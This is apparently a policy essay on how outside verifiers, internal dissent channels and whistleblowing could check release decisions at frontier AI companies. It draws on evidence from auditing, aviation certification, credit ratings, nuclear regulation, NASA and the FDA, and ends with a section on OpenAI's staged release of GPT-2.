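The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would each have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

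The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

This would be a real right to escalate, and it would cover models that a company uses only internally. The verifier would have a duty to raise concerns, so it could not quietly drop one to stay on good terms with the company. The Secretary would have to consider the referral but could disagree with it, which avoids most of the problems of giving every objector a veto. The time limits would also reduce the damage from a false alarm.

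However, the developer would still hire the verifier. Licensing would exclude unqualified firms, but a developer might still choose the most lenient licensed firm. The bill seems written with this risk in mind, because it would require Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

Under the bill, verifiers would also assess whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Most of these laws deal only with danger. This bill would let a verifier consider how users might benefit from a model, but not order a company to release it.

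The summary includes no whistleblower protections. An earlier draft with many of the same ideas did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Without these protections, employees might hesitate to tell a verifier what the records leave out, as Apollo's and METR's sources at OpenAI might hesitate now. Passing Grassley's bill would not entirely solve this, because a private verifier is not one of its permitted recipients for disclosures.

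As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have blocked states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Blocking these laws might have indirectly weakened SB 53's whistleblower protections, because employees can't usefully report violations of rules that no longer apply. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had not released the full text.

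The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would add a government gatekeeper, which is different from letting employees or evaluators challenge a company's existing gatekeepers.

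Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the new Congress meets in January. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then.

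## Evidence on gatekeepers in other industries

Under the FRONTIER Act, AI developers would hire the verifiers who judge them. Companies already hire their own financial auditors, bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and Boeing employs people who certify its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. These gatekeepers have a much longer record than those at AI companies. In one Indian state, researchers changed who chose and paid gatekeepers and measured the effects.

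### Why a gatekeeper would refuse

An accountant who won't sign false accounts can block a fraud without having any authority over the company. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, argued that the law should punish such gatekeepers for failing to refuse only if four conditions hold: ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers, gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse, gatekeepers can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, and wrongdoers cannot get round a refusal by finding someone more willing.

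AI companies seem to meet the first condition, since California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to deter a large developer. The last condition is harder to meet, because a company that dislikes one outside evaluator can invite another. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) is more sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that supporters must show that adding penalties for gatekeepers deters wrongdoing more efficiently than punishing only companies and individuals, and that they rarely can.

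Gatekeepers might also refuse approval in order to protect their reputations. In theory, an auditor with many clients should never risk its good name for one client's fees. John Coffee's book *Gatekeepers* (2006) examines why this did not work before the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, two American companies with false accounts. *Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox 2008), a review of the book, lists Coffee's four explanations: conflicting interests within the gatekeepers' own firms, weak competition, a decline in the value of a good reputation, and less risk of lawsuits. Behind these was the fact that managers hired and fired most gatekeepers, because the shareholders whom gatekeepers were supposed to protect were too scattered to do so themselves.

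Coffee (2007), in *The Role and Impact of Credit Rating Agencies*, gives the example of David Duncan, the partner at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen who handled Enron. His career depended on keeping Enron as a client, so he had more reason to be loyal to Enron than to Andersen. Andersen would bear most of the damage if Enron's accounts turned out to be false.

As a safeguard, Andersen had a group of experienced accountants without close ties to clients review difficult judgements. According to Fox, the group lost influence in the firm's last years, and the Enron team apparently did not need its approval. Microsoft similarly bypassed its joint safety board with OpenAI when it tested GPT-4 in India.

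Andersen's auditors at WorldCom correctly guessed that managers would be most likely to inflate profits by recording running costs as investments. But the auditors wanted to please the managers and win consulting work, so they did not check for this. An evaluator of AI models could fail in the same way, by thinking of the right test but not running it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator, the auditors and the factories still all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Some auditors charged as little as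 $200, which would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes.

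- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

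Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors did not expect to be checked. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did.

Auditors under the old rules tended to report readings just below the limit, probably because these attracted little attention. The table shows how many particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

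| Rules | Auditors' readings | Engineers' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old: the factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New: random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses | 39% | 14% |

If the factories had really been just within the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

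Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI companies, where people often talk about the character of gatekeepers.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the researchers could not distinguish the small drop in air pollution from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

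Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% above it. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An accurate AI evaluator may likewise have little effect on a company if no board or regulator responds to its findings.

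### Four changes in one package

All 233 factories got the same package of changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Auditors who were paid more but not re-checked could have kept inventing numbers. Re-checks without random assignment would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, because factories would still have preferred to hire lenient ones.

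The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution under these rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses helped, but they began at every factory under the new rules at the same time, so something else that changed that year may explain the rise. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at factories under the old rules after engineers re-checked their work.

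The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. The experiment lasted only two years, and the results might have worsened later if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. It is still the best evidence in this section because the researchers could compare similar factories under different rules and check the auditors' readings against independent ones.

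### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, delegates much of the work of certifying a new aircraft to the manufacturer's staff. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives check that designs meet FAA rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these representatives directly, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

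Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described several cases in which authorised representatives had failed to protect the FAA's interests. Some knew, for example, that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and that the pilot had considered the result catastrophic. The certification relied on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.

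The FAA was badly placed to discover such problems itself. The transportation department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about a change that made MCAS more powerful. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The FAA was supposed to check Boeing's gatekeepers, but it depended on Boeing for information and was itself open to pressure.

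In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision. But it took place before the crashes, while Boeing was still certifying the 737 MAX, so the company had a clear warning that some of its gatekeepers did not feel free to object.

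In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each representative individually and prohibiting manufacturers from interfering with their work. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the system had made interference harder but still left room for retaliation, particularly over pay and the order of layoffs. Giving a regulator a say in who becomes a gatekeeper is therefore only a partial remedy if the company still controls that person's career.

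### Credit ratings before 2008

Bond issuers pay credit rating agencies to judge how likely the bonds are to default, which gives the agencies a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies also rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which investment banks assembled from pools of mortgages and other debts. Individual analysts were fairly well insulated from the conflict. Coffee explained that each might have thirty or forty clients, and that committees usually made the important decisions.

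The agencies themselves were more exposed to pressure from clients. A few investment banks brought them much of their CDO business, negotiated over ratings in advance and could easily switch to another agency. After Moody's, one of the three main agencies, downgraded a series of mortgage-related securities in July 2007, its share of the relevant market fell from 75% to 25%. Protecting individual reviewers may not be enough when their organisation depends on a few powerful clients.

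Coffee cited two economists who had compared corporate bonds and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) that Moody's rated Baa, its lowest investment-grade rating. Over five years, 2.2% of the bonds and 24% of the CDOs defaulted. Moody's replied that 2005, the last year of those data, was unusual. Its own figures, for periods ending in 2006, were 2.1% and 17%, which still made a CDO about eight times as likely to default as a bond with the same rating.

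Coffee thought the most plausible explanation was that the banks had enough leverage to get inflated ratings. The agencies may also have honestly misjudged new and complicated products. Two later studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise make it less likely that honest error is the whole explanation. In one, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

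Griffin and Tang studied ratings of collateralized debt obligations within a single credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. A right to escalate is meant for staff like the surveillance team, whose judgement was better than the published ratings reflected.

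Having investors pay for ratings would remove one conflict of interest, but Coffee doubted that their fees could support the main rating agencies. Investors can share a rating with others who haven't paid for it, and the agencies had barely broken even when they relied on investors' fees before the early 1970s. Gujarat avoided this problem by paying auditors from a central fund, so neither the factories nor the readers of the audit reports had to pay them directly.

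### What made gatekeepers more reliable

Who appoints and pays the gatekeeper appears to matter a lot. *The Role of Gatekeepers* (2014), a chapter in a handbook on financial regulation, attributes most of gatekeepers' limitations to how they are funded. At AI companies, removing payment would still leave the problem of appointment, because even an unpaid evaluator such as Transluce works by invitation. The Trust's say over outside reviewers at Anthropic is better, though still far from random assignment.

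Re-checks would be fairly easy to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind a release decision without telling the first evaluator which ones. Andersen's experience suggests that the people under review should not be able to opt out. A company could also publish how often the results disagreed, so outsiders could judge the evaluator as well as the model.

Gatekeepers also need to see all the evidence, preferably without relying on the company to select it. Auditors in Gujarat could take their own readings. The FAA's engineers could not examine a change they did not know about, and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach likewise did not know that evidence was missing until they noticed gaps in OpenAI's transcripts. When gatekeepers can't collect their own evidence, they need employees who will tell them what is missing.

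Finally, gatekeepers should not suffer much for refusing. An auditor assigned to a factory in Gujarat could report a violation without losing a client. By contrast, Moody's lost two-thirds of its market share after it downgraded securities, and some Boeing representatives feared for their careers. Outside AI evaluators risk losing access, and safety staff risk losing their jobs.

It is hard to say which of these conditions matters most, because they often occur together. People study Enron and the 737 MAX because something went badly wrong, and similar arrangements may have worked elsewhere without anyone noticing. Only the Gujarat study had a randomly chosen comparison group, and it changed several conditions at once.

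A weak gatekeeper can be worse than none if its approval brings legal benefits. *Compliance Gatekeepers* argues that authorities should treat corporate wrongdoers leniently for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least work transparently. Under California's proposed SB 813, an AI developer with a lenient certifier could have gained legal protection without making its models much safer.

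### Pollution is easier to measure than AI risk

The legal limit for particulates in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An engineer could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same method ten days later. No comparable limit separates safe AI models from dangerous ones. Evaluators can repeat a test of whether a model finds software flaws, but careful experts may still disagree about whether the result makes a release too dangerous.

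Coffee drew a similar distinction within finance. He thought a public body could oversee auditors successfully because the profession already had an agreed method for audits. Rating agencies had no agreed method. Standard & Poor's relied more on numbers and rules, while Moody's left more to its committees' judgement, so he doubted that a regulator could define what an investment-grade rating should mean. AI evaluation is closer to credit rating in this respect. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can eventually count defaults, but a dangerous model may never cause a visible accident.

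The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification under detailed standards. The assumption about how quickly pilots would react was precise enough to test, and a Boeing simulator session had cast doubt on it. Better standards for AI would help, but only if someone who knows that a standard's assumptions are wrong can raise the problem and have it considered.

There are also far fewer AI evaluators. Random assignment was practical in the Gujarat experiment because 42 audit firms worked in the two regions in the first year, but OpenAI has agreements with four evaluators, each with a different speciality. Evaluators also need time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing, and longer assignments would suit AI companies better than a new evaluator for each model.

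These industries also provide little evidence about excessive caution. The auditors, rating agencies and Boeing representatives all had reasons to approve too much, and the failures were missed dangers. An AI gatekeeper who expects blame for a disaster but not for withholding a useful model could be too cautious. Appointing and paying gatekeepers independently would not necessarily correct that, but re-checking their decisions could, if the re-checks covered decisions to withhold models as well as to release them.

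## Evidence on direct escalation in other industries

Some of Boeing's authorised representatives worried about the personal consequences of reporting pressure. Other organisations have tried to prevent this problem by giving staff a formal right to take a disagreement past the manager responsible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, created a process for this in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found few public cases in which dissent had changed a policy.

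### How dissent works at the NRC

NRC staff have two formal ways to disagree. They can use "non-concurrence" to object to a draft while colleagues are still reviewing it, or a "differing professional opinion" to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. Under the NRC (2023) directive on differing professional opinions, an employee normally has to discuss the disagreement with managers first. If that doesn't resolve it, the employee can start the formal process, which has six steps.

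1. The employee writes down the agency's position, their own view and what could happen if the agency doesn't change its mind. They can also nominate people for the review panel.
2. A programme manager screens the submission, ideally within 10 business days, and may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to settle it.
3. If they can't agree, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people. The chair usually comes from a different office and can't be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's own boss. One member should come from the employee's list.
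4. The panel tries to agree a summary of the issues with the employee, examines records, interviews people and writes a report. It should ignore the employee's possible motives.
5. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, decides the case and gives the employee the reasons.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them.

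Contractors can use the process but can't appeal. Employees who want to hide their identity can ask a manager to submit the opinion for them. They also keep their separate right to go to the inspector general or Congress.

The panel is fairly independent, but the right of appeal matters because the manager who makes the first decision may head the office whose position is in dispute. Someone who rejects the panel's advice has to explain why, and the employee can show that explanation to a more senior official.

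The process has been slow. The 2023 directive aimed for a decision within 135 business days and an appeal ruling within another 77, or about ten months. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for 10 days without the generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and some of its staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. Lochbaum, who worked for the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, reported that the panel confirmed several of their criticisms. But a review lasting 135 business days would end long after the 62 days had run out.

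### Few cases and uncertain results

According to NRC (2014), staff filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and November 2014, or two to three a year. The agency issued decisions on 24 of them. More recently, staff have used the two formal processes at most about ten times a year in total, while the agency has made thousands of decisions a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A formal right to escalate has therefore not led to many objections at the NRC, although some staff may have kept quiet out of fear.

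It is hard to say how often these objections changed a decision. The best evidence comes from the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), in which an internal panel reviewed all 47 case files since 1994. The panel recommended awards for two employees whose objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions". That is 4% of the cases, but the panel was looking for people who deserved more recognition and was not trying to count changed decisions.

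The panel set aside six other employees because the agency had already rewarded them adequately, though some of their objections may also have changed decisions. It recommended letters of commendation for five more. The panel therefore saw a contribution worth recognising in 13 of the 47 cases, or 28%. The share of cases in which an objection changed a decision was probably between 4% and 28%.

A low share would not prove that the process had failed. The agency may usually have been right, and managers who knew that staff could escalate may have settled many disagreements earlier. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) noted that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff resolve informally. The people he interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep its formal processes even if those processes never changed a decision, because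 it valued giving staff a formal hearing. Such a hearing is a good way to treat employees fairly, but an AI company that wants to catch dangerous models needs its process to change some decisions.

### Fear of using the process

NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) consists mostly of an internal study of reprisals. The study collected staff surveys from more than two decades.

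| Year | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Is the climate favourable for using the formal dissent process? | 25% yes, 40% no |
| 1998 | Is it safe to speak up at the NRC? | 45% yes |
| 2015 | Is it safe to speak up at the NRC? | 77% yes |
| 2015 | Would you be willing to use either formal dissent process? | About 62% yes, 15% no |

Staff clearly felt safer in 2015 than in the 1990s, but nearly all of the improvement came before 2009. Among those unwilling to use the formal processes in 2015, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. About a third of all staff thought using the processes would harm a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it would.

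The study found no conclusive evidence that reprisals were widespread. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) interpreted the findings more harshly. He noted that the study's author knew both dissent programmes well, having managed them for years. The agency redacted the figures for employees who had objected, because there were so few that readers might have identified them.

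Two 2014 surveys of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff who had raised objections had very different results. In the first, the NRC contacted the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. Nine replied, and all nine felt that management had heard them. Seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. In the second, about three-quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63% felt excluded from work activities, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views.

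The first survey left out anyone who had quit, which probably made the process look better. The second may have mainly covered non-concurrence, which the NRC was also assessing that year. Someone who objects to a draft often has to confront the manager who is trying to finish it, so non-concurrence may cause more resentment.

Bad reviews after an objection don't prove retaliation either. In 2010, the NRC's inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings immediately after filing non-concurrences, but could not establish that the objections were the cause. An AI company would have the same difficulty. But according to the NRC study, colleagues who believe that someone suffered for objecting may stay silent even if the belief is wrong.

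### NASA before and after Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found three requests for images, none of which succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who needed the images. When she could not identify a formal requirement, she stopped the effort to get them.

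Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to managers. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The investigators observed that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, though the engineers needed the images to find out whether it was. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when they felt the GPT-4o update was wrong but couldn't say why. Images alone would not have saved the crew, but the investigators concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early enough, a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

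NASA created a limited channel for reporting safety concerns after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. After the loss of Columbia, it added a process for resolving a wider range of disagreements. The board that investigated the Columbia accident had recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA now separates authority over technical standards from authority over programmes. If people can't agree on an important issue, they write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management. They can take it as high as NASA's administrator.

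The reforms had an early test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal further, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

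One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Comparing two missions also can't show whether the reforms made accidents less likely, because NASA had also improved the shuttle's fuel tank and inspections. But Griffin knew that two senior officials disagreed with him and why, while Rocha's strongest objection never reached the managers who could have acted on it.

### The eteplirsen appeal

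In 2016, a senior reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the agency's own process for scientific disputes to challenge the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Patients with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, so their muscles break down and they usually die young.

The main trial had only 12 boys. Four received a placebo for the first 24 weeks, and then all 12 took eteplirsen. FDA reviewers did not think the trial showed that the drug slowed the disease. In a separate group of 12 boys, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought even a small increase was reasonably likely to help patients, which was the standard for accelerated approval.

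Woodcock decided to approve eteplirsen against her reviewers' advice. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed. An internal board examined the dispute and reported to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock's judgement. The FDA approved the drug in September 2016, about two months after the appeal.

Later evidence has done little to support the approval. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against authorising eteplirsen in 2018. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the FDA's original 2021 deadline for reporting a confirmatory trial. In 2025 a placebo-controlled trial of two related Sarepta drugs missed its main goal, though this is only indirect evidence about eteplirsen. Nine years after the approval, no placebo-controlled trial had confirmed that eteplirsen slows the disease.

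Unger therefore seems to have been right that the evidence was weak, but the approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. He and Woodcock disagreed partly about how much uncertainty was acceptable when boys were dying and had few other options, and withholding an effective drug would also have harmed them.

Unger could formally appeal to someone above Woodcock and got an answer before the drug reached the market. But an appeal provides less protection if the person hearing it defers to the original decision-maker. Califf had reason to defer because Woodcock had far more experience with drug approvals. An AI company's board may be similarly inclined to defer to its chief executive or chief scientist, and would then need independent experts to help it judge an objection.

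The FDA also published the internal memos, so patients, doctors and other regulators could read both sides. Critics could then compare later results with each official's predictions. If an AI company overruled a similar objection, outsiders would learn much more from reading both arguments than from a system card that gave only the company's conclusion.

### What studies of many companies can show

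Larger samples give a better idea of whether staff notice problems that gatekeepers miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and tried to identify who first revealed each one. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, ahead of auditors at 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission at 7%. The media and regulators from outside the financial markets each accounted for 13%.

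Employees revealed more frauds than auditors did, even though auditors had a professional duty to examine the accounts. But no group revealed most of the frauds, which suggests a company shouldn't rely on any one group. In 82% of cases where the employee who spoke up was publicly named, they said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

Money may have made employees more willing to accept that risk. They revealed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were less available. Other differences between health care and those industries could explain part of the gap. For example, employees may recognise false bills more easily than other kinds of fraud.

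The study could count only frauds that became public and led to lawsuits. Employees may have known about many others and said nothing. The study also did not assign reporting rights to some companies and withhold them from others, so it can't show that a new right would have exposed more frauds.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses a hotline provider's records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines later, and to pay less. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

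This is encouraging, because a company might otherwise take a busy hotline as a sign of serious misconduct. But Stubben and Welch could not randomly assign levels of hotline use to companies. Well-managed companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws, in which case the reports would not have caused the better results. Controlling for a company's size or performance can only partly address this. Conversely, companies with more misconduct may receive more reports, which would hide some of the benefit.

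Both studies are also about corporate misconduct. An employee can often prove fraud with a document, while an AI tester may have only an uncertain prediction about what users will do with a model. The studies are therefore stronger evidence for giving staff a channel to report broken rules than for giving them a right to challenge a release decision.

### Stop-work authority on Deepwater Horizon

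Some industries let any worker stop a dangerous job immediately. This is stronger than a right to escalate, because work can't resume until someone has dealt with the concern. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico had this authority on 20 April 2010, when gas from a well exploded and killed 11 of them.

That evening the crew had tested whether cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. Pressure in the drill pipe repeatedly rose when it should have stayed at zero, a sign of a leak. Some people on the rig were puzzled and ran a second test. They eventually accepted a mistaken explanation for the pressure and went ahead, relying on a reading from another pipe, and nobody used their authority to stop the work.

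The main problem seems to have been that the crew misunderstood the test. Permission to stop is of little use to people who have convinced themselves that nothing is wrong. The crew could have called engineers on shore for a second opinion, but no procedure required this when a result was confusing.

Fear may also have played a part. A few weeks before the explosion, a survey for the rig's owner, Transocean, found that 46% of crew members thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey also rated the rig fairly strong in many aspects of safety management. It can't show whether fear kept anyone silent on the night itself.

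After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, US regulators required offshore operators to have stop-work programmes. Workers on the rig already had the right to stop work, so the requirement's value depends on whether workers can recognise danger and feel able to act on it. An AI company that let testers pause a release would have to decide which test results should automatically trigger a second opinion, so that the pause did not depend entirely on one person's confidence.

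### Designing a right that staff can use

The cases support four features fairly well, though none of this evidence isolates the effect of a single feature. The first is a reviewer outside the objector's chain of command. Rocha did not want to go over his managers' heads, while an NRC employee can bring a case to a panel whose chair normally works in another office. An AI company could let the objector nominate one panel member and exclude anyone who worked on the model's release. The eteplirsen appeal suggests that the panel also needs enough expertise to disagree with a respected leader.

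Objectors also need a review deadline early enough to affect the decision. The NRC began replacing its slow timetable for reviewing objections in March 2026, after Congress and the president pushed it to license reactors more efficiently. It now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15. According to Nuclear News, staff handling a case will work on nothing else until it is finished, and two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases are too few to show whether faster reviews are as thorough. Still, an AI company could delay a release by two weeks much more easily than by six months.

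The NRC will also rank each objection by its importance to safety and spend more time on the serious ones. This is sensible if the ranking is right, but an employee may object because managers have underestimated a danger, so those managers should not do the ranking.

A written answer prevents the recipient from simply filing an objection away. POGO distinguishes channels that report dissent to leaders from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, is the first kind. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, compared it to a shredder. But a 2013 message sent through it by the diplomat David Holmes reportedly led the department to reconsider how it divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan.

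POGO thought that channels were much more likely to produce identifiable changes if they required a conclusion. Written answers may also make staff more willing to use the channels. Harrison noted that FDA managers who reject a recommendation must explain why in a memo, and that the agency's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. The improvement may have had other causes, but publishing answers takes little effort, and a company could remove confidential details first.

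Finally, objectors need protection that works in practice. The NRC's directive forbids reprisals and encourages managers to consider rewarding useful dissent, but many staff doubted that the process was safe to use. An AI company could have someone outside the management chain check an objector's performance ratings, pay and assignments for several years after the objection. That person could investigate an unexplained change while the records still existed, without waiting for the employee to prove retaliation.

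## Objections to withholding a model

Most of the objectors at the NRC, NASA and the FDA wanted more caution. Many of the people who think an AI company is too cautious, by contrast, are customers, independent researchers or foreign officials. They don't risk losing a job at the company by objecting, but they also have no manager there to complain to.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It then released larger versions in stages, four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

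Withholding the full GPT-2 model did the most harm to researchers who lacked access to it. Some of the work they had to postpone was defensive, since OpenAI later released the full model partly to help people detect GPT-2's output. OpenAI chose which partners could study the model earlier, and its final account of the process mentions no way for anyone else to appeal. People who disagreed could argue in public or try to build their own copy. One outsider who trained a model of the same size decided not to release it, even though its release would have had less impact than the original's, according to *Addendum*.

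When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In another partner's survey, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. So withholding the largest version had probably prevented little harm by then.

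The lack of misuse doesn't show who was right in February, because the danger may have been small from the start or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The last few months of the delay are harder to defend. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Someone with a right to a reasoned answer could have asked whether that justified making researchers wait.

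### Claude Mythos Preview

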